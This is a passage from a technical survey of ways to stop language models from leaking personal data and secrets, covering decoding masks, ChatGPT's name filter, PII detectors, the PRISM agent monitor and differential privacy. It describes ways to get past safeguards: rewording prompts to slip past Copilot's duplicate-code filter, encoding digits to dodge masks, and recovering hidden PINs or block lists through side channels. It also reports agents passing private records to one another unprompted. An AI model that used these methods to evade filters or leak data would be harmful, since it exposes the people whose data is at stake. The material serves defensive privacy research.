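Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a mask of this kind cannot make the correct answer less likely if it permits that answer and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the answer's probability by the product of the $Z$ values along its path, none of which exceeds 1. If the model would have given the right helpline with probability 0.6 and the product is 0.75, the probability rises to 0.8. In tests on mathematics problems and letter puzzles, ruling out invalid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

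The proof fails when the mask excludes the correct answer. For example, a mask that bans all ten-digit numbers also blocks the helpline number a customer asks for. A list of allowed numbers works for a shop with twenty helplines, but a general-purpose chatbot would need an up-to-date list of every public phone number.

### What a "provable" guarantee covers

*Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* promises "provable privacy guarantees". If the software is correct, a mask makes the probability of any output that matches a forbidden pattern exactly zero, regardless of the prompt or the number of attempts. But the guarantee applies only to strings that match a pattern, and the same information can be written in a form that matches none.

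For example, the model could write the last digit as the word "nine", put an unexpected space before it, or spread the digits over several lines until the first ones have left the rolling window. If a pattern for e-mail addresses starts to match only at the @ sign, "j.smith42" is already on the screen, and a reader who knows where Smith works can guess the rest. The sentence about the village dentist's alcoholism contains no structured identifier for a pattern to match.

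Ippolito and colleagues showed that altered copies easily get past an exact filter. They tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot with its option to block suggestions that match public code. The filter stopped the suggestion when they prompted Copilot with the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake. But when they wrote the prompt as a comment in another programming language, Copilot reproduced the entire function as a comment. Using French variable names also got past the filter.

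Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter without such prompts. When given passages that occur many times in public text, Copilot continued them with changed capitals, different spacing or small errors, but a person would still recognise the results as copies.

MemFree had the same weakness. The researchers tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. They gave each model 50 tokens of a training passage and let it write the next 50. MemFree made the continuations much less similar to the originals, but some close copies remained, many of them lists of numbers. After ten matching tokens, the filter may change only one token before the model resumes copying the list, so a list of phone numbers could have one wrong number among several correct ones.

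A model can also convey a banned word without using any part of it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Say It!* with the game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using forbidden words. They used 194 Italian cards and two open models, Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Two kinds of mask were tested. The first banned tokens in advance if they shared a beginning with any form of a forbidden word. This blocked 469 tokens per card on average. On one card, it blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions, because the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The second mask was applied only after the model had finished a word. If the word was forbidden, the software went back to its first token, blocked that token at that position and let the model try again. This is much more precise, but a streaming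 service can use this method only if it has not yet sent the word to the user.

The results for Gemma show how well each method enforced the rules, which also banned the target word and words that share its root.

| Method | Descriptions with a forbidden word | Descriptions that followed all the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 52.1% | 34.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.6% | 91.2% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 0% | 98.5% |
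| Check after each word | 0% | 96.4% |

Eight people then tried to guess the target words. They guessed correctly for 38.1% of the descriptions written under a mask and 23.4% of those written under an instruction. The models could therefore still convey the idea when the obvious words were masked. Masking's advantage over instructions is less certain, because the percentages correspond to about 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance.

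Some masked descriptions may also have been easy to guess because they contained the target word, which the masks did not cover. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of its masked descriptions, compared with 3.1% of those it wrote under an instruction. A privacy filter could fail in the same way if it blocked a patient's name and phone number but not their address.

In Taboo, the model's task is to make someone guess the word. An assistant that mentions a patient by accident has no such task, so its masked answer may move on to something else. But if a user asks for clues to the patient's identity, the assistant's task is much closer to Taboo.

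### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, removed the text already on the screen and showed an error message. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names that had a similar effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

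An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database attributes the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. Unlike a logit mask, which would have let ChatGPT continue the sentence with other words, this list rule ended the answer. Willison (2024) notes that it affected only the consumer apps. OpenAI's models still produced the names through the developer API, so the filter had not changed what the models themselves could write.

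Brian Hood's case shows why a company might want such a filter. Hood, an Australian mayor, had worked for a banknote printer involved in a bribery scandal. Fortune (2023) reports that ChatGPT's output listed him among those found guilty. According to his lawyers, he had reported the bribes and was never charged. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, said in a comment on Techdirt that the filter dates from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood. Techdirt's own writer regarded explanations of why the names were on the list as speculation.

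OpenAI did not comment on individual cases. A spokesman said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The company said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It removed that block, but the other names remained blocked.

Blocking a name affects everyone who has it. If a false claim about one Brian Hood leads to a block, ChatGPT also cannot answer questions about any other Brian Hood. Name blocks also affected harmless prompts. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that including "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Blocking a name also does not delete what the model has learned about the person, which matters where the law requires erasure.

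The blocks also drew attention to the people they were meant to protect. Anyone could find out whether a name was on the list by typing it into ChatGPT. Willison points out that many of the names belonged to people who had complained about false statements by the chatbot, so a block could suggest that the person had complained. A filter that gives the same vague reply for many reasons would reveal less, but it would make mistakes like the David Mayer one harder to notice.

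A silent mask can also reveal its list. In the example of the private number, the filter blocked only the correct last digit. Someone who asked many times might see every other digit in that position but never a 9, and conclude that the number ends in 9.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested this problem on a larger scale. The researchers simulated a filter that blocked all 20-token sequences from a model's training data, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to it. They recovered about 90% of the keys by observing what the filter blocked, although the attack required around 340,000 queries. Query limits would slow such an attack. A filter with broad patterns also reveals less than one with exact secrets, since an attacker who discovers that it blocks all ten-digit numbers learns nothing about any particular person.

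### Telling the model what not to write

The simplest alternative is to write "do not reveal phone numbers" in the prompt. The model can then take meaning and context into account, which no list can do. But the instruction only changes the token probabilities, and it may not change them enough to prevent a leak.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured when such instructions fail. The study gave the model Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Each prompt was sampled 16 times, for 40,000 answers in total. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

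Rana fitted a curve to the results, where $P_0$ is the probability of the word without the instruction:

$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.95+2.76P_0)}}$$

The curve gives a violation rate of about 17% at $P_0 = 0.5$ and 45% at $P_0 = 1$. If the same relationship holds for personal data, instructions are least effective for the numbers a model has memorised best. A mask reduces the probability of a listed string to zero however well the model has memorised it. However, the study tested single words on one fairly small model, so its percentages are not estimates of leak rates for current services.

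Naming the forbidden word in an instruction can also make the model more likely to produce it. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the instruction failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. In most failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not enough. Naming personal data carries a further risk, because an instruction such as "never mention 555-0142" puts the number in the context, where the model can copy it even if it had never memorised it.

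Instructions work better in some models. In the Taboo study, gpt-oss-20b used a forbidden word in 16% of its descriptions when it answered directly, but in 1% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first helps only if the service also protects the reasoning text, since a model may well mention a forbidden word there while working out how to avoid it.

The wording of the operator's instruction may also matter. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of instructions that matched their usual way of writing code, but a smaller share of those that went against it. Instructions to use something also appeared easier to follow than instructions to avoid something. For a clinic's assistant, "refer callers to the front desk" may therefore work better than "do not give out doctors' numbers", though the study tested only code generation.

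### Suppressing personal data inside the model

Other researchers try to weaken the internal processes that produce personal data. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a patient's name. Software could then reduce that feature's activity while the model writes, leaving the other features unchanged.

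Researchers usually judge such methods by whether the correct phone number or name becomes less likely. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test is too easy to pass. A strong enough disturbance in any direction can make a specific number less likely by disrupting the model's work in general.

One experiment used three open models with eight or nine billion parameters, fine-tuned on artificial medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. For each kind of data, one feature was selected at each of three depths in each model, which gave 36 cases. The experiment compared the effect of reducing that feature with the effect of an equally strong push in a random direction.

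Of the 36 cases, 17 passed the usual test. Only one also passed the stricter test, which required the selected feature to have at least five times the effect of the random push and the correct tokens to fall clearly in the model's ranking. In that case, which concerned names in Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the feature changed the model's scores on three general tests by at most one percentage point. In two cases that failed the stricter test, the scores fell by 12 to 34 points.

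The Taboo study also found this approach unreliable. When Candussio and colleagues suppressed the features most strongly associated with the forbidden words, Gemma still used one of those words in 31.4% of its descriptions. Suppression also affected unrelated behaviour, switching nearly 45% of the descriptions in the guessing test from Italian to another language. In this condition, the model received no instruction about the forbidden words, so suppression was the only safeguard. The same would be true of a filter for secrets that the operator does not want to put in the prompt.

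Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (*PATCH*, 2025) instead alter connections between parts of the model. They fine-tuned small models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, then looked for connections that contributed to predicting personal data by comparing the model's behaviour on original sentences and on versions with a different name, location or nationality. They selected the connections that scored highly for all three kinds of data and set them to zero or to an average value.

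The researchers sampled about four million tokens from each model and measured what share of the personal data in the judgments appeared in the output. For GPT-2 Medium, this share fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from about 9 to 10. Across the models they report reductions of 80% to 86%, although the maximum in their abstract is 65%. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots have.

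Lowering the leak rate can also give an attacker more reason to trust the personal data that still leaks. The researchers combined PATCH with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of individual training records. GPT-2 Large then exposed only about 1% of the personal data in the judgments, but around 80% of the personal data it produced was genuine.

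## Detecting personal data and secrets while they are being written

A mask needs a pattern or a list of strings. A detector can also use the surrounding words to distinguish a sixteen-digit order number from a card number. However, most detectors of personal data are designed for finished text.

### How accurate detectors are on finished text

Cisco's detector, described in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, shows what a small current system can do. The researchers adjusted it and three competitors so that each wrongly flagged a given kind of identifier in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on two collections of artificial texts, AI4Privacy and Nemotron. A dash means there was no comparable category.

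| Identifier and test set | Cisco | NVIDIA GLiNER | Fastino GLiNER2 | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, AI4Privacy | 90.4% | 80.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Phone number, Nemotron | 99.5% | 98.9% | 91.5% | 86.6% |
| Credit card number, AI4Privacy | 97.6% | 68.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Social security number, AI4Privacy | 92.3% | 49.4% | – | – |

OpenAI's detector found the most phone numbers in AI4Privacy and the fewest in Nemotron, so a detector's recall on one dataset is a poor guide to its recall on other text. Recall also varied by language in one comparison of card, social security and tax numbers, where Cisco's detector found every English example but only 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

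Recall also depends on what counts as personal data. The table uses Cisco's own labels, which count most identifiers only when the text gives some context. AI4Privacy's original labels also include strings without that context, such as the supposed passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" When the researchers scored the same outputs against the original labels, the Cisco detector's recall for driving licence numbers fell from 90.9% to 30.6%.

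A detector can find most personal data and still raise many false alarms. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's detector on artificial medical consultations. The detector found 81.8% of the personal data (its recall), but only 32.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision). It did much better on e-mail addresses and phone numbers than on names and postal addresses, and it scored close to zero on names in Ukrainian and Persian text.

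Rule-based detectors do worst on sensitive facts with no fixed format. In *REDACT* (2026), a test in 25 languages, a rule-based detector found only 7% of the most sensitive data. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found that search patterns caught 8% of leaks, while a language model used as a judge caught 92.6%. Most of the leaks in their tests were paraphrases.

Systems score lower on broader tests, which often use F1, a combination of precision $P$ and recall $R$ calculated as $2PR/(P+R)$. All eight published systems in *PIIBench* (2026) had an F1 below 0.14 across 48 kinds of data, largely because each covers only a few kinds. People also find the task hard. In *RedactionBench* (2026), which uses its own score for redacting documents, the best AI models reached 0.81 on 48 documents and people reached 0.77.

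### What a detector loses when the text is unfinished

OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels each token as the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, as a complete identifier, or as ordinary text. According to de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, it reads the text on both sides of each token and then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole input. A later token can therefore change the label of an earlier one, but the last token of an unfinished answer has to be labelled without any later text.

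Suppose an assistant writes "4111 1111 1111 1111 is your order number." When the last digit appears, the assistant has not yet written the words that identify it as an order number rather than a payment card number. To use those words, the service would have to hold back the digits until the sentence ends. If the assistant writes "Your order number is" first, the detector already has the context it needs.

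De Bourcy and colleagues warn that even in complete text, their detector can miss secrets split up by other characters and can flag harmless random-looking strings, such as sample keys.

Speed is another limit. On Cisco's test hardware, Privacy Filter typically took 174 milliseconds per text and Cisco's detector took 20. At the rate given earlier, one token every 40 milliseconds, Privacy Filter could not recheck a typical text after every token, so it would have to check groups of tokens from a buffer.

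### Falling entropy as a warning

The model's probabilities contain information that the text does not. When a model copies a fixed string, it usually becomes very certain of each next token. Entropy measures how uncertain it is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The table compares the earlier sentence about Dr Varga with an invented case in which a model is halfway through copying a key. Both cases have only four possible tokens.

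| Situation | Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally likely | 0.25 each | 2.00 bits |
| Open sentence, "You can reach Dr Varga on" | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 1.37 bits |
| Middle of a copied key | 0.99, and 0.0033 for each of the others | 0.10 bits |

In secret scanning, "entropy" refers instead to how random the characters of a string look. A key can have high entropy in this sense even when the model copying it makes predictions with very low entropy at each step.

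Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, prove an upper limit on entropy during copying. If the model gives the next token of the string a probability of at least $q$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$H\leq h(q)+(1-q)\log_2(V-1)$$

where $h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. The limit corresponds to the case where all the other tokens share the remaining probability equally.

For a choice among ten digits, the limit is 0.11 bits at $q=0.99$ and 2.58 bits at $q=0.5$, out of a maximum of 3.32. A phone number that the model copies with near certainty therefore produces a clear signal, but one that leaks in only one of a thousand answers, with a probability of about one half per digit, may produce almost none.

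The proof also shows only that reliable copying means low entropy. Entropy can be just as low when the model is completing a proverb, a standard legal clause or a line of code, so a low value does not establish that the model is copying a secret. The signal may also come too late, because entropy can still be high when the model generates the first token of a secret, which is the whole secret for one-token passwords like those in the earlier experiment.

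Tapwal and colleagues measured entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.094 in outputs that leaked a secret and 0.183 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups, so the groups overlap heavily. They describe 0.254 as the level at which their monitor should step in, but the average clean output is below that level. Entropy can contribute to a detector, but it cannot separate leaks from ordinary text by itself.

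### How PRISM combines sixteen signals

PRISM monitors AI agents that can read files containing passwords and API keys, the codes that give one program access to another. For example, an agent fixing a fault may copy a key from a settings file into a summary, even though nobody asked for the key.

After each token, PRISM calculates sixteen signals $f_1,\dots,f_{16}$ and combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1:

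$$r_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1f_1+\dots+w_{16}f_{16}+b)}}$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each signal counts, and $b=-2.195$ keeps the score low when the signals are weak. Tapwal and colleagues fitted these values on part of a set of 195 tasks from a simulated healthcare company and kept the rest for testing.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier pattern | Text shaped like an e-mail address, IP address or similar identifier | 0.883 |
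| Divergence | How far probability is concentrated on a few tokens | 0.778 |
| Low entropy | Certainty about the next token | 0.554 |
| Tool use | Whether the agent called an external tool | 0.274 |
| Unsafe tokens | Total probability of tokens typical of keys and passwords | 0.237 |
| Repetition | Whether a token repeats one of the last few | 0.210 |
| Risk trend | Share of steps at which the risk score rose | 0.188 |
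| Credential style | Text shaped like a key or password | 0.158 |
| Keyword density | Share of nearby words related to credentials | −0.072 |
| Seven other signals | Two measures of internal activity, three of attention to different sources, overlap with source text, and long runs of digits | 0 |

PRISM lets a token through if its score is below 0.30 and replaces it with a placeholder if the score is from 0.30 up to 0.60. At 0.60 or above, it marks the text as redacted and stops that agent's output. Long runs of digits have no weight, so this version would probably need new training before it could protect phone numbers.

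Finally, PRISM checks the completed text for fragments of known secrets. It takes every run of eight consecutive characters in each secret and stores only its hash, a code that is easy to calculate from the text but hard to reverse. It then hashes the output in the same way and looks for matches. The stored hashes reveal little about random keys, but they would offer much less protection for phone numbers, because an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million eight-digit strings.

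The full version needs access to the model's token probabilities, which an outside company may not have. In a smaller test of 200 tasks, a text-only version leaked in 1.4% of cases.

The main test used 2,000 synthetic tasks set in a simulated payment company with 40 secrets. The tasks ranged from ordinary configuration reviews to explicit attempts to extract credentials. For each task, a planner agent divided up the work, then a researcher gathered information, a coder wrote code and an executor produced the final output. Each agent used a different open model with seven to nine billion parameters and added its text to a context that all later agents could read.

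| Defence | Tasks that leaked | Reported recall | Fall in leaking tasks, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | – | – |
| Presidio, a detector of personal data | 65.8% | 0.054 | 5.4% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% | 0.280 | 21.9% |
| detect-secrets, a scanner for keys | 43.3% | 0.279 | 27.9% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 19.2% | 0.520 | 52.0% |
| Span Tagger, which labels each token | 15.0% | 0.562 | 56.2% |
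| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.712 | 71.2% |

### Checking PRISM's results

No task leaked with PRISM, although its reported recall of 0.712 would normally mean that 28.8% of leaks got through. The last column of the table suggests that the study calculated recall as a share of all 2,000 tasks, because the fall in leaking tasks divided by 2,000 equals the reported recall for eight of the nine defences, including PRISM. PRISM prevented leaks in 1,424 tasks, which is 71.2% of 2,000. As a share of the tasks that would have leaked, its recall is 100%, and Span Tagger's is about 79%.

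Tapwal and colleagues give two explanations of the recall figure. In one appendix, they write that recall counts individual suspicious passages, some of which PRISM can miss without releasing a complete secret. In another, they define it as the share of leaking tasks in which the live monitor acted before the final check. Under the second definition, the final check would have had to catch leaks in the remaining tasks, about 410 of them, but they also report that it caught no additional leaks.

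The reported share of unmodified outputs, 89.3%, is harder to explain. If 71.2% of tasks leak without a defence and none leak with PRISM, at most 28.8% of the original outputs can have passed unchanged. The risk scores also suggest many more changes than reported, because 77.1% of outputs scored 0.30 or higher, the level at which PRISM starts replacing tokens.

One possible explanation is that PRISM often stopped the work early. In a breakdown of 25 interventions, 18 first occurred at the planner, before any agent had read a secret. The later agents may then never have fetched the secret, leaving nothing to remove from the final output, but the user would still receive a different result from the original. In those 18 cases, PRISM cannot have been detecting a copied secret and may have reacted to the kind of request instead.

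The claim of zero false positives has a similar problem. Of the 576 tasks that did not leak without a defence, 30.8%, or about 177, scored above 0.65. PRISM should have stopped all of them under its own rule. In the 200-task test, its precision was 0.864, so about one alarm in seven was false. Removing the entropy signal in that test avoided one false alarm without missing any more leaks, so the evidence that entropy improves the detector is weak.

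The comparison with other defences also gives PRISM an advantage. The researchers used the competitors with their default settings, whereas PRISM had learned from a very similar set of agents. All the competitors except the prompt instruction also checked text only after an agent had finished it. The results for a language-model judge and a simple rule-based filter are identical in every column, which is implausible for two such different methods. A fairer test would let each competitor learn from the same 195 tasks and check a buffer before any text entered the shared context.

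PRISM seems less sensitive than pattern matching to small changes in spelling. Inserting a space after every four characters cut the detection rate of detect-secrets from 98.6% to 4.1%, while PRISM still detected 95.9% of secrets. However, the secrets appear to have been altered in existing outputs. A model that has to encode a secret while writing it may be less certain of each token.

PRISM may well have stopped every leak in this benchmark, but the results do not establish how much useful work it also stopped.

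### How leaks accumulate between agents

Once a secret is in a shared context, every later agent can repeat it. The formula for repeated answers then applies again. For $k$ later agents that each have at least a probability $d$ of independently repeating the secret, the chance of a leak is

$$P\geq 1-(1-d)^k$$

With $d=0.1$ and three later agents, this is at least 27%. With ten later agents, it is at least 65%.

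Tapwal and colleagues argue that dependence between agents strengthens this conclusion, because each copy makes further copies more likely. This increases the number of copies without changing the chance of at least one, since the first copy already exists. Dependence can even lower that chance. If some tasks make all three agents repeat the secret and others make none of them repeat it, the overall chance stays at 10%.

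Adding agents does not always increase leaks in the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business on five older models, once with a single agent and once with two. They counted a leak whenever private data appeared somewhere the task did not require it.

| Where private data leaked | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
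| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Anywhere measured, including shared memory | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In one healthcare workflow, an agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent before returning a harmless appointment confirmation to the user. A check on the final answer would have missed the leak.

In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), data leaked internally but not in the final answer, so a check of only the final answer would miss the leak. This figure is a share of all runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that such a check misses. Among runs with a leak, the check would miss about 61%. In a separate comparison without attacks, a filter on the final answer reduced leaks there from 48% to 1%, while internal leaks stayed at 31%. A message to another agent also releases data, so a service has to check it before the next agent receives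 it.

### Personal data in visible reasoning

If a service streams a model's reasoning, personal data can reach the reader before the answer begins. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested six models with eleven kinds of artificial personal data, from names to credit card numbers. They put one item in each prompt and then asked for it, although the models were not supposed to repeat personal data.

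The models revealed the item in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning. For social security numbers, the rate for Meta's Llama 3.3 rose from 4% to 100%. The reasoning prompt also included instructions to recall the earlier conversation and return the item in a fixed format, which may account for part of the increase.

A second experiment varied the number of tokens available for reasoning. For five of the models, the table shows the share of tests in which each one leaked.

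| Model | No reasoning | 138 tokens | 345 tokens | 690 tokens | 1,035 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 73.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.6% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 48.9% | 56.7% |

For the four open models, even a short reasoning step raised leakage, and longer reasoning made little difference, so limiting its length would not have helped much. OpenAI's o3 behaved differently, but the shorter limits often cut off its responses, so its low leakage rates at those limits are partly due to unfinished text.

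Ahrend and colleagues then compared five filters. Their risk-weighted F1 counts a missed card or social security number nine times as heavily as a missed name.

| Filter | Average recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 41.4% | 0.632 |
| Simple word-based classifier | 32.1% | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2, a small detector of names and identifiers | 56.0% | 0.841 |
| OpenAI o4-mini as judge | 49.2% | 0.682 |
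| Claude Opus as judge | 84.8% | 0.741 |

Claude Opus caught the most personal data overall, while GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive kinds. The results varied greatly with the model that produced the text. Claude Opus had a risk-weighted F1 of 0.998 on text from Llama but only 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1, where the simple search patterns did best.

All five filters read complete responses, and for at least GLiNER2 and the two judges, the kind of data to look for was specified in advance. A live service would have neither advantage. If it used another company's model as the judge, it would also have to send that company the text it was trying to keep private.

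## Leaks that do not appear in the text, and formal limits on them

Masks and detectors can act only on text that breaks a rule. But everything in a model's context slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens it writes, even when the answer is about something else. Someone who can measure those changes may be able to work out a secret from answers that never mention it.

### A PIN hidden in random numbers

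Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of the open model Qwen3-8B, with an instruction not to reveal it. They then asked the model for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999. The lists looked harmless, but the probability of each number depended on the PIN.

An attacker with a copy of the model can work backwards from a list. They put a guessed PIN into the same prompt and calculate how probable the list would have been if the guess were right. For a candidate PIN $s$ and a list made up of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the score is

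$$\ell(y;s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid s,\,y_{<t})$$

Dividing by $T$ gives every list the same weight, however many tokens it contains. The attacker adds up the scores of all the lists and chooses the PIN with the highest total.

A single list reveals little about the PIN, but the evidence multiplies across lists. Suppose each list is typically 1.6 times as probable under the correct PIN as under a wrong one. One list leaves all 10,000 PINs plausible, but after 20 lists the factor is $1.6^{20}$, or about 12,000, which makes the correct PIN more likely than all the others combined.

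To rule out simple copying, the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly. A random guess would be right 0.01% of the time. The correct PIN was among the five best candidates in 36 cases, so an attacker allowed five login attempts would have got in 72% of the time.

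Even with one list, the attacker could often tell which of four PINs was in the prompt, or that there was none. They were right 77.2% of the time on this easier task, compared with 20% by chance. Stricter instructions helped only partly. In a repeat of the test, accuracy was 79.2% with the original instruction, 60.0% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, and 44.0% when it warned of an audit for leaks.

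The attack needs favourable conditions. The attacker must have the model's weights, know the prompt template or a close approximation, and know that the secret has four digits. In the experiments, both the secret and the requested output were numbers. The leak also depends on the model having many plausible continuations. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model wrote almost the same list every time and the attack's accuracy fell to chance.

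The attack was also much weaker on other models. It recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of these models worked much worse than scoring them with Qwen itself, so an attacker cannot simply use a different open model to attack a closed one. For now, companies that run an open model with a prompt others can guess are the most exposed.

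Bhardwaj and colleagues also added random noise to the logits of 22 number tokens. Recovery fell from four of six PINs to one with moderate noise and none with stronger noise. However, the noisy runs also used lower-precision model weights, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the noise.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Streaming can reveal the topic of a conversation even to someone who cannot read it. Encryption hides the content of each message but not its size or timing, and a streamed answer consists of many small messages. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth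 of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. But there were too few unrelated questions to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean about five false alarms for every correct alarm.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed messages. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect separation of the two groups. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but GPT-4o mini again benefited much less. A buffer that gives a detector time to check the output can therefore also make the traffic less revealing.

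### Differential privacy

No list of forbidden strings can cover a leak through random numbers, so a guarantee against it has to apply to every possible output. Differential privacy provides this kind of guarantee. It limits how much the probability of any output can depend on one protected piece of data. A system $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

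for every set of outputs $S$ and every pair of inputs $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in the protected data. If $\delta$ is zero, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable with the protected data as without it, or the reverse. A small positive $\delta$ allows rare exceptions.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient's file is in the context and initially thinks the chance is 1%. The table shows the most they could learn from the output if $\delta$ is zero.

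| $\varepsilon$ | Maximum probability ratio | Highest possible belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 therefore gives strong protection, while an $\varepsilon$ of 10 allows an attacker to be nearly certain. These are upper limits on what an attacker can learn, and a real one may learn much less.

The guarantee also depends on the protected unit, meaning the data that differs between $D$ and $D'$. This can be one training record, everything one person contributed, or a passage in the context. Protecting training records does not protect a medical file that the model reads while answering. Similarly, protection for one passage does not cover copies of the same information in other documents or in the model's original training data. The usual analysis covers only the text of the answer, so the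 size and timing of network messages can still leak information.

### How the limit grows with every token

Each token can reveal a little more about the protected data. Basic composition, the simplest way to account for this, adds up the $\varepsilon$ values of all the tokens. If each token has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, including the protected passage can change that token's probability by at most about 5%. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the total is $200\times0.05=10$, so the whole answer could be up to 22,026 times as probable with the passage as without it.

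That worst case would require every token to be as revealing as the limit allows, and always in the same direction. In practice some tokens make the presence of the passage look more likely and others less, so part of the evidence cancels out. Tighter accounting takes this into account with the Rényi divergence, which measures an average ratio between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ rather than the largest one:

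$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

The sum runs over every possible output $x$, and the order $\alpha$ is a number above 1. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. As Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, note, a limit of $\varepsilon_0$ on one token keeps its divergence below $\tfrac12\varepsilon_0^2\alpha$. The divergences of $T$ tokens add up, and converting the total back into an ordinary privacy guarantee gives

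$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12 T\varepsilon_0^2\,\alpha+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$$

The provider can choose the $\alpha$ that makes this smallest. For 200 tokens at 0.05 each and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the best $\alpha$ is about 8.4. The first term is then 2.1 and the second 1.9, for a total of about 4. Apart from the small allowance for $\delta$, the maximum ratio falls from 22,026 to about 53.

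| Tokens | $\varepsilon$ with basic composition | $\varepsilon$ with tighter accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 38.8 |

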